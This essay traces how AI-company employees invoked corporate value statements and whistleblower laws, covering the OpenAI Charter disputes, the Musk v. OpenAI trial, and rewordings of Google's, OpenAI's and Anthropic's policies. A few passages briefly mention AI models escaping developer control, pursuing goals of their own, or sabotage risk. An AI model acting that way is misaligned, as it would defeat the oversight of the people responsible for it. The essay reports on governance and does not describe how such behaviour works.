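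New York's RAISE Act has no section on employees and bars private lawsuits over violations (New York State Senate's *S. 8828*). Cooley says the March amendments removed the employee protections, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates their removal to an earlier stage of the bill. Once the act takes effect, New York's general whistleblower law should still cover someone who reports that a company has violated its framework.

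### What the framework laws leave out

Most of the disputes at Google would have fallen outside both acts. Under them, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Neither a censored search engine nor ordinary cloud computing for a border agency does any of these things. Software that marks vehicles in drone footage for a human analyst would also be hard to fit within the definition, even if the strikes that followed killed more than 50 people.

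Both acts also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. California's also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. Employees who object to a Pentagon contract would therefore get little help from California's act, even if the developer's framework seemed to support them. Neither act makes a promise about customers, surveillance or human rights enforceable, or a general statement of purpose.

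The lawsuit that has come closest to testing these protections so far doesn't use them. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in June 2026 over his dismissal in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect. In Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which gives only his side, Kim says he had repeatedly warned that the company's chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons and that it treated racial groups differently. He alleges that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, replied that "AI safety is useless" and fired him in the week he was due to present his concerns to the company's leaders.

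Kim says that he chose xAI over its competitors largely because of its "espoused commitment to AI safety and ethics", and that Musk's public warnings about AI had persuaded him the company would take the risks seriously. His lawyers rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law rather than on those statements, and say he believed that xAI's conduct violated laws on weapons, consumer protection and other subjects. Like the "Don't be evil" plaintiffs, he also claims a breach of the covenant of good faith, a claim that *Guz* makes hard to win.

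If xAI had fired Kim a year later, SB 53 might have helped him, but he would have had to show that he was a covered employee. He led a team that built research tools and took on a safety project alongside that work, so xAI could have argued that he was not responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of covered employees' reports, which should give the first public indication of how much they use the law.

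## The OpenAI Charter in staff and alumni letters

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the mission in its Charter, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is also a charitable purpose that state attorneys general can enforce. The framework laws don't provide this legal footing. Staff were arguing with their leaders about the mission well before any of them tried to have it legally enforced.

### Two readings of the mission in November 2023

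In 2023 a nonprofit board of six people controlled all of OpenAI, including the company that sold ChatGPT. On 17 November, four of the six removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that the board's responsibility was still to "advance OpenAI's mission and preserve the principles of its Charter", but they didn't name a principle he had broken.

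One of the four, Tasha McCauley, gave more detail in a recorded deposition that a jury heard in 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, she cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders, and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. By her account, this threatened the mission because a board that can't rely on its chief executive can't tell whether the company is pursuing that mission.

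Three days after the board fired Altman, most of the staff signed a letter to the directors. They wrote that the way the board had removed him "undermined our mission and company", and that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". The signatories said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman.

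The signers also accused the directors of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They evidently thought the remark was so plainly wrong that they didn't need to argue against it. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, reportedly said it to an executive who had argued that the board had a duty to keep the company in existence.

The Charter supports Toner's remark. It says that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome", and it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival, so OpenAI might one day have to give up the race. The staff could also quote the Charter, which says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. OpenAI could not stay there without its researchers, who would also have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, which had no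 Charter and owed its duties to shareholders. So even on Toner's reading, the directors needed to explain why that outcome would be better for humanity. The signers complained that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests.

OpenAI's board had the legal authority to decide what the mission required. It had a duty to apply the company's stated purpose and the power to overrule management, and the Google protesters of 2018 had no comparable body. OpenAI's staff defeated the board with an extreme form of the bargaining power Belfield described, since their departure would have left it governing a company with almost no employees.

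The 700 employees who signed had mixed motives. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. When a coalition of nonprofits later told California's attorney general that staff had been protecting their own money, the company's lawyers replied in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". A former employee who had signed disagreed, saying that people had millions of dollars at stake and discussed it at the time, and that many who didn't trust Altman signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, also signed, though she later testified that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial,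 former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of how staff read the Charter, though they are good evidence that staff wanted the company to survive.

Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. A law firm later reviewed the firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had since added five independent directors, a whistleblower hotline and a Mission & Strategy Committee.

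### What departing staff could not say

Several people who worked on safety left in the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May. They had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI was carrying an enormous responsibility "on behalf of all of humanity".

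Leike's phrase recalls the Charter, but his complaint that his team had struggled to get computing power was more telling. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem the team was working on. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former employees and others, listed this among OpenAI's broken promises. The promise is easier to check than a claim that a product launch benefits humanity, because anyone with access to the company's records could see whether the team got its 20%.

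Most employees who left said little in public. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused, and thought this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

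A former employee who signed an agreement to keep quiet could not safely argue in public that OpenAI was neglecting its Charter. The Charter states a duty to humanity, but OpenAI was privately paying for the silence of the people best placed to judge whether it met that duty.

Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had been unaware of the threat. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that allowed OpenAI to do so. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. The change took press coverage and one person's willingness to give up a large sum of money, and it did not depend on showing that the clause broke the Charter.

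### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees.

They asked companies to accept four commitments:

- not to prohibit criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money people have earned;
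- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who release confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers cited their employers' own warnings about the dangers of AI, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rather than the Charter. These warnings served as admissions that the risks were worth warning about, and citing them avoided any argument over what the mission meant. The signers also explained that ordinary whistleblower protections wouldn't help because those cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

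The signers also wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known such structure, and it had recently lost a fight with the company's chief executive. Ten months after the letter, four of the signers, including Kokotajlo, asked a court to help preserve nonprofit control of OpenAI. The two positions are compatible, since nonprofit control could be worth keeping even if it was not enough on its own.

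OpenAI had met part of the first request before the letter appeared by dropping its non-disparagement clause. It replied to the letter by pointing to its hotline. California later required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel like the one in the second request, but not a route to an outside organisation. The fourth request, for protection when staff make confidential material public, goes well beyond the California act.

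Rosie Campbell also resigned from OpenAI, after the company dissolved the AGI Readiness team, where she worked, in late 2024 and she couldn't find another post there doing the work she wanted. In 2026 she told a jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work, according to Piedmont Exedra.

### Twelve former employees address a court

By then OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Elon Musk, who had co-founded and funded OpenAI and now owned a competitor, xAI, was suing to stop the plan. On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to accept an amicus brief, a filing in which people who aren't parties to a lawsuit offer the court their help. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* lists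 Kokotajlo and Campbell among the twelve.

The brief is the fullest account of how OpenAI used the Charter internally. The twelve former employees worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024. They said that leaders took the Charter's commitments "extremely seriously" and repeatedly told staff about them, and that people inside the company treated the commitments as binding. Altman stressed the importance of the nonprofit's oversight at an all-hands meeting in late 2020, according to Firstpost's description of the brief in *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025).

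Recruiters also told candidates that OpenAI's nonprofit structure set it apart from Google and Anthropic, and managers used the same argument to keep employees who were thinking of leaving, including some of the twelve. This makes the complaint stronger than a charge of hypocrisy, because the company benefited from its promise if people turned down other jobs to work there. The "Don't be evil" plaintiffs had tried to base part of their case on a similar claim of reliance. The twelve did not ask for damages, but wanted the court to understand that nonprofit control had been a real commitment.

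The brief also cited the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it instead, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The twelve former employees argued that a company answerable to investors would have little reason to keep this promise. That seems right, since keeping it would mean giving up a market just when it became most valuable.

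Todor Markov, one of the twelve, was much harsher about the Charter in a separate declaration, calling it a "facade", according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Goldman reports that Markov had concluded from the dispute over exit agreements that Altman lied to staff, which made him doubt that Altman had ever been sincere about the Charter. His view is in tension with the brief he supported, because it is harder to argue that the Charter guided decisions if it was a facade. Perhaps staff treated it as binding while the chief executive did not, in which case both accounts could be true.

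OpenAI responded that its nonprofit would remain in place and its mission would stay the same. It said it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of these former employees, including Markov, now worked.

The judge never accepted the brief. She wrote in a footnote to her 1 May order that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues she had to decide. The footnote is reproduced in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She had earlier accepted briefs from the advocacy group Encode and from Delaware's attorney general. A commenter on the post sensibly explained that friends of the court are supposed to supply legal argument, while facts should come from witnesses whom the other side can question. The commenter added that if Musk wanted these facts in the case, he could have got evidence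 directly from the employees.

Musk's lawyers called one of them, Campbell, to testify a year later. OpenAI's side challenged her by asking whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Charter's sentence about the cutting edge of capabilities counts against her answer.

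### From the Charter to the charitable purpose

Five of the twelve also signed Not for Private Gain, the open letter that lists OpenAI's broken promises. It is dated 17 April 2025 and addressed to attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. Fortune reported that the signers also sent it to the nonprofit's board, and that they included nine former employees at launch. The published list has ten, along with law professors, nonprofit groups and Nobel laureates such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

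OpenAI had proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors balance a stated public benefit against the interests of shareholders. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

The signers started their argument from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, the document that legally creates a corporation and sets its purpose, rather than from a possible breach of the Charter. OpenAI's articles commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and state that it isn't organised for anyone's private gain.

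A charity with a specific purpose can't abandon that purpose, while an ordinary company can switch businesses whenever its directors expect to make more money. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control such a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Actions that clearly threaten those goals exceed their legal powers, even when directors with no personal stake have approved them.

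The attorneys general can enforce that duty on the public's behalf, Jennings because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation and Bonta because its charitable assets are in California. Former employees cannot enforce it and can only write to these officials.

The purpose also has to be specific, because almost any successful AI company could say that its products benefit humanity. Not for Private Gain uses the Charter to clarify what the purpose means. Courts interpret articles of incorporation much as they interpret contracts. Delaware's courts consider other evidence only if the wording is ambiguous, while California's also consider it if it supports a reasonable reading of the wording. The signers argued that the articles are clear enough on their own, but that the Charter confirms their reading if a court has doubts.

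On that reading, building AGI is only one means of achieving the purpose, because the Charter allows OpenAI to succeed by helping others and commits it to stop competing in some circumstances. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Altman had said in 2018 that OpenAI published the Charter "so the public would hold us accountable". The signers quoted OpenAI's leaders to explain a legal duty that would exist whether or not anyone felt embarrassed, whereas Google's staff had quoted principles in the hope of embarrassing managers into keeping them.

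The signers' follow-up letter in May explained a second legal role for the Charter. OpenAI's for-profit company was governed by an operating agreement, a contract that set out the duties of the people running it. As quoted by Not for Private Gain, the agreement put the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" before any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI had announced in 2019 that all investors and employees signed agreements to that effect. As far as is known, Google never put its AI Principles into such a contract.

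Suppose OpenAI could earn $10 billion by releasing a model early, but its directors thought the release somewhat dangerous. The operating agreement required them to put the mission first, and the nonprofit's board could step in if they didn't. An attorney general could in turn hold that board to its duty. The default rules for a public benefit corporation would let the directors weigh the $10 billion against the danger. Only shareholders with a large enough stake could sue them for neglecting the public benefit, and the signers knew of no reported case of such a suit.

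The signers also argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control. They compared OpenAI's plan to a hypothetical nonprofit, created to develop nuclear technology safely, selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The comparison works only if control of OpenAI matters a great deal to the mission, and the nonprofit's record in November 2023 gives some reason to doubt that it does. The signers evidently saw this problem, because they asked the states to preserve the board's authority, to give it more independence, staff, money and information, and to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.

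### OpenAI quotes the Charter back

OpenAI's most detailed public defence is the letter its lawyers sent Bonta on 15 May 2025. It responds to the Californian nonprofits' 9 April petition rather than Not for Private Gain's, but the legal issues overlap.

The lawyers quoted the Charter too, choosing the mission and the sentence about the cutting edge. They argued, roughly, that the restructuring serves the mission because OpenAI can't make sure that AGI benefits humanity unless it stays among the leaders. Staying there, they argued, takes enormous amounts of computing power and expensive researchers, which donations could never fund. They added that investors want ordinary shares, that many had declined to invest because of the unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

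Not for Private Gain had quoted the same sentence about the cutting edge, and its signers accepted that it describes part of OpenAI's strategy. They argued that staying ahead of competitors helps humanity only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead, and that the best reason to believe this was the nonprofit's duty to put humanity first. This is a strong argument against the original plan, which would have removed that duty from the people building AGI.

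OpenAI's lawyers didn't mention the Charter's promise to stop competing, the only passage in it about what OpenAI should do when a rival is ahead. A company that fears "far better funded" rivals might be expected to discuss it. The lawyers could have replied that no rival qualified, and they did describe the competition as for-profit companies without charitable missions. But that reply would have raised the question of who decides which rivals share OpenAI's values.

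OpenAI's letter also quoted the brief by the twelve former employees, who had called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard". The letter used the quote to support the structure OpenAI had adopted in 2019. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, so quoting the brief no longer conflicted with its plans.

In the letter, OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to any change in the mission. But it conceded that, under Delaware law, those directors must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. The follow-up from Not for Private Gain had identified this as the main defect of the revised plan. A nonprofit can fire a director who puts profit first, but the replacement would have the same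 legal duty to weigh profit.

### What the states required

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft about 27%. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The company's mission must be the same as the nonprofit's.
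- On safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to a model or stop its release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the states advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

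The second condition matters most here because it partly restores what the operating agreement had provided. In the $10 billion example, the directors would have to ignore the money if they treated the danger as a safety issue. They could still weigh profit against the mission when deciding, for example, how much to charge hospitals or whether a product gives one customer too much power. The condition's effect may therefore depend largely on what OpenAI classes as "safety and security".

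| What Not for Private Gain wanted to protect | Before the restructuring | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | On every question | On safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Enforcement by attorneys general | Through the nonprofit's full control of the business | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and OpenAI's commitments to the states |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No |
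| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit; Microsoft's licence excluded it | Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI |

The safety committee can apply a stated purpose before a decision is final, which is the main part of procedural standing. It is stronger than Google's reviewers because it belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release. But the conditions don't let an employee bring a case to it and get a ruling. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe can use the hotline or write to the committee, much as engineers at Google could ask for a review.

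### The Musk trial

Musk's lawsuit offered the only chance of a court ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. In November 2024 he asked for an order stopping the restructuring, arguing that OpenAI might never get the states' approval, and the judge refused. She also ruled that he couldn't seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf, as OpenAI (2026) reminded the court after Musk asked for any damages to go to the charity. A former engineer would be unlikely to be allowed to act for the nonprofit when a co-founder who had given tens of millions of dollars was not.

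Musk could still pursue claims of his own. He said that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it to enrich themselves. The Charter was of limited use for these claims because OpenAI published it in 2018, after he had left the board. As the Effective Altruism Forum post pointed out, that may have been too late to show what Musk and the other founders had agreed, and he couldn't easily claim to have relied on the Charter when he made his earlier gifts.

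The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Besides Campbell and McCauley, the jury heard from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Schizer testified that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission and that its board shouldn't tolerate a chief executive who withheld information. He also thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 and 2025 deals without properly checking what it got in return.

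A lawyer for Microsoft, which Musk had also sued, replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission the nonprofit couldn't afford. Schizer answered only that it could have had more. Not for Private Gain implies a different answer, that the issue was the nonprofit's authority, not its money, and that it couldn't buy back the authority it had given up.

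On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Both of his remaining claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, failed because he missed the time limit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, so its verdict does not show whether the former employees were right.

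The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the result would set a precedent for looting charities. The judge suggested that he would struggle to win an appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that when the time limit ran out is a question of fact, and that she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. No appeals court had ruled by early December 2026.

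### Who changed the plan

The attorneys general probably had the most influence on the restructuring, because they could have gone to court to block it. OpenAI said it kept nonprofit control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general's offices. In December 2024, more than three months before former staff wrote to her, Jennings told the court in Musk's case that she was reviewing the plan. Events outside the dispute may also have influenced the safety conditions. In September 2025, she and Bonta wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots and said safety would be part of their review.

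Investors got much of what they wanted. SoftBank, a Japanese group investing up to $30 billion, could have cut that by $10 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure. After OpenAI revised the plan in May, SoftBank's finance chief said that nothing had really changed for the group. The restructuring removed the profit caps that former staff had asked the states to preserve.

Musk's role is harder to judge. He lost every ruling that would have stopped the deal, but his lawsuit made public some of the founders' early emails, which Not for Private Gain cited. His offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025 also made it harder to claim that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was worth nothing. But he gave OpenAI a convenient way to dismiss its other critics. In a letter answering a coalition of Californian charities, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that Musk and other powerful detractors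 had "sponsored a false narrative".

Former staff can't claim credit for the May decision, because they wrote to the attorneys general only eighteen days before it, after Californian nonprofits had already approached them. They more plausibly influenced the details. In May they asked for the power to fire the company's directors, which press reports had described as undecided, and OpenAI confirmed it to Bonta that same month. They also asked the states to make the directors put their duty to the mission and the Charter first. The October terms require this only on safety and security, which looks like a compromise between that request and the ordinary law of public benefit corporations. Lawyers in the two states could have thought of it without help, and neither attorney general has publicly credited the letter, but the former employees had worked under the old rules and could tell the states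 which ones had mattered.

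## How companies reworded or removed their statements

A company can usually change its published value statements whenever it likes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all done so since 2018, and they haven't always given a reason. Rewording a statement is much easier than restructuring was for OpenAI, which first had to satisfy two attorneys general.

| Date | Text | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason |
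|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version dated 5 April 2018 | Google's code of conduct | Preface opens with "Don't be evil" and explains it; last line repeats it | Preface refers to "Google's values"; last line unchanged | None; Google declined to comment |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI's usage policies | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" | Clearer rules, and room for some national security work |
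| 4 February 2025 | Google's AI Principles | A list of "AI applications we will not pursue", including weapons and some surveillance | No list; AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | AI is now a general-purpose technology; global competition; democracies should lead |
| Tax filing for 2024 | OpenAI's mission statement | AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None in the filing |
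| 28 October 2025 | Legal status of the OpenAI Charter | Operating agreement puts the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of profit | Mission comes first on safety and security; otherwise directors balance it against other interests | Investors wanted ordinary shares |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Won't "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Stronger safeguards become industry recommendations; "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | A careful developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe |

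### The motto Google kept

Google's current code of conduct still ends with "Don't be evil", though many people believe the company deleted the line in 2018, and Fortune (2025) described it as "dead and buried for about seven years". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s “Don’t Be Evil” No Longer Prefaces Code of Conduct* points out that the closing line was already there when Google cut the preface above it, so the company didn't move the motto to the end. The word "evil" now appears once in the code, down from four times.

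The cut removed Google's explanation of the motto but left the instruction to speak up. In the old preface, which 9to5Google reproduces, Google wrote that the motto was partly about "following the law, acting honorably, and treating co-workers with courtesy and respect". An employee could have quoted that against a manager who claimed the motto was only about search results.

The date is weak evidence that the Project Maven letter, which quoted the motto, prompted the change. The New York Times had reported the letter one day earlier, but Google is unlikely to have redrafted its code of conduct overnight, and an archived copy from 4 May still has the old preface. Quartz reported that Google declined to comment, so the reason remains unknown.

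### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI's usage policies are rules for customers, but employees could also see from them which customers the company was prepared to serve. Until 10 January 2024 the policies banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI then dropped the military ban and kept the one on weapons. The remaining ban probably doesn't cover software that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers, which the old wording would have covered. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the change left room to support military operations that don't directly involve developing weapons.

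This edit narrowed a prohibition but did not make it depend on weighing competing considerations. An employee who objects to a project can still use the text to show that it breaches the prohibition, but fewer projects would do so.

OpenAI first said it wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, its spokesman added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, a trade site, the company said that under the old policy "it was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed". That is a fair complaint, since few people who oppose military AI object to fixing security flaws in open-source software. But an exception for defensive security work would have solved the problem. The year before, OpenAI had also declined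 to say whether it would enforce the ban at all, so employees may have lost less than the change in wording suggests.

The changes to OpenAI's mission statement are harder to judge. Willison compared the nonprofit's tax filings and found that the filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. OpenAI could reply that the new wording matches its 2018 Charter, where the mission didn't contain those words either. But the restructuring ended the contractual priority of the Charter's principles over profit.

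### What Google removed from the AI Principles

Google announced its new AI Principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They introduced three "core tenets" (bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress) without mentioning that Google had removed its list of prohibited applications. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Google left the 2018 text online and added a note at the top that it had updated the principles, so anyone can compare the two versions.

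Google kept the balancing test almost word for word but softened the rest of the text. In 2018 it called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern" its work, whereas in *Our AI Principles* they "guide" it. Google originally promised people affected by AI "relevant explanations, and appeal", but now promises "feedback mechanisms". The principles still mention international law and human rights, but no longer as grounds for refusing a project. Google now promises "appropriate" oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with them.

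If Google sold a government a system that identifies protesters by their faces, an engineer could argue under the 2018 text that the system violated "internationally accepted norms" on surveillance. The engineer could also cite the minimum standards that Google named in 2022, such as necessity and proportionality. If the facts supported this argument, the sale would break Google's promise no matter how useful the system was. Under the 2025 text, the engineer would have to argue that the benefits don't substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and management could reply that it has weighed them and thinks they do. The engineer may have the better judgement, but could no longer use the text to show that Google broke a promise.

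Senator Ed Markey complained in a letter to Pichai that the revision was "raising more questions than answers" about which technologies Google would and wouldn't develop (Senator Markey's office, 2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) called the shift "stark" and predicted "a race to the bottom".

### Whether the principles changed

Hassabis was then Google DeepMind's chief executive, a job he gave up in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Within ten days of the rewrite, he told Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He went further in his interview with Perrigo, saying that "nothing's changed about our principles". In the same answer, he said that Google had "updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous, so he wasn't denying the edit. In his view, the balancing test hadn't changed.

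He gave two main reasons for the update. First, people could no longer assume that democratic values would win, so Google ought to work with governments. Second, capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available, so a refusal by Google would do less than before to limit who could get them. He said Google would focus its custom work on fields where it was unusually capable, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them.

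These are reasonable arguments for working with governments, but they don't explain why Google had to remove the weapons clause. The 2018 principles already allowed the work Hassabis gave as examples. They named cybersecurity among the military work that Google would continue, and nothing in them prevented it from helping to defend against biological attacks.

Turner, the research scientist who later resigned over Google's Pentagon deal, replied that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. "Both statements cannot be true," Turner wrote. He also argued that a rule decided case by case isn't a principle, because people commit to a principle beforehand so that they can't argue their way around it once the benefits look large.

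Turner is right about the text, though his definition of a principle is narrower than the usual one. "Do more good than harm" is also a principle, and judges apply balancing tests all the time. But judges usually have to hear both sides and explain their decision, and someone can often appeal. Google weighs benefits against harms in private, through what Hassabis called "the right committees" and "the right people". Hassabis's account is defensible as a description of how executives think, but the new text is much weaker than the old one as a promise that employees can check.

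### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The early versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If a new model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop. Semafor called this a "binary trigger", and employees could check whether the company had followed it.

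The promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In the first version, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. After that, Anthropic could have cited the footnote to an employee who quoted the promise. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic didn't correct them.

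Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Another of Anthropic's reasons was that crossing a threshold was expensive, which gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had done so.

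That incentive was becoming a problem in practice. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold defined by the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, though it concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 replaced it with a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. This equally supports Anthropic's claim that the old rule was distorting its judgement and a critic's view that the company changed the rule just as it was about to apply. In Anthropic's favour, it had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for one to cross the threshold.

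Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had replaced hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments", though he thought it more honest to drop the commitments openly than to break them quietly.

An employee who objects to a decision at Anthropic still has more commitments to cite than one at Google. The reports have deadlines, and Anthropic shares unredacted copies with much of its staff, so an engineer can read the company's reasoning and point out what is missing. Anthropic also committed to keeping the safeguards it already had, whatever its competitors do. An engineer could show a breach of any of these commitments. But if Anthropic argues in a report that a dangerous model is worth releasing, the engineer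 can only disagree. Anthropic keeps separate documents for its legal duties, so an employee who wants to use California's law on safety frameworks might have to quote one of those instead.

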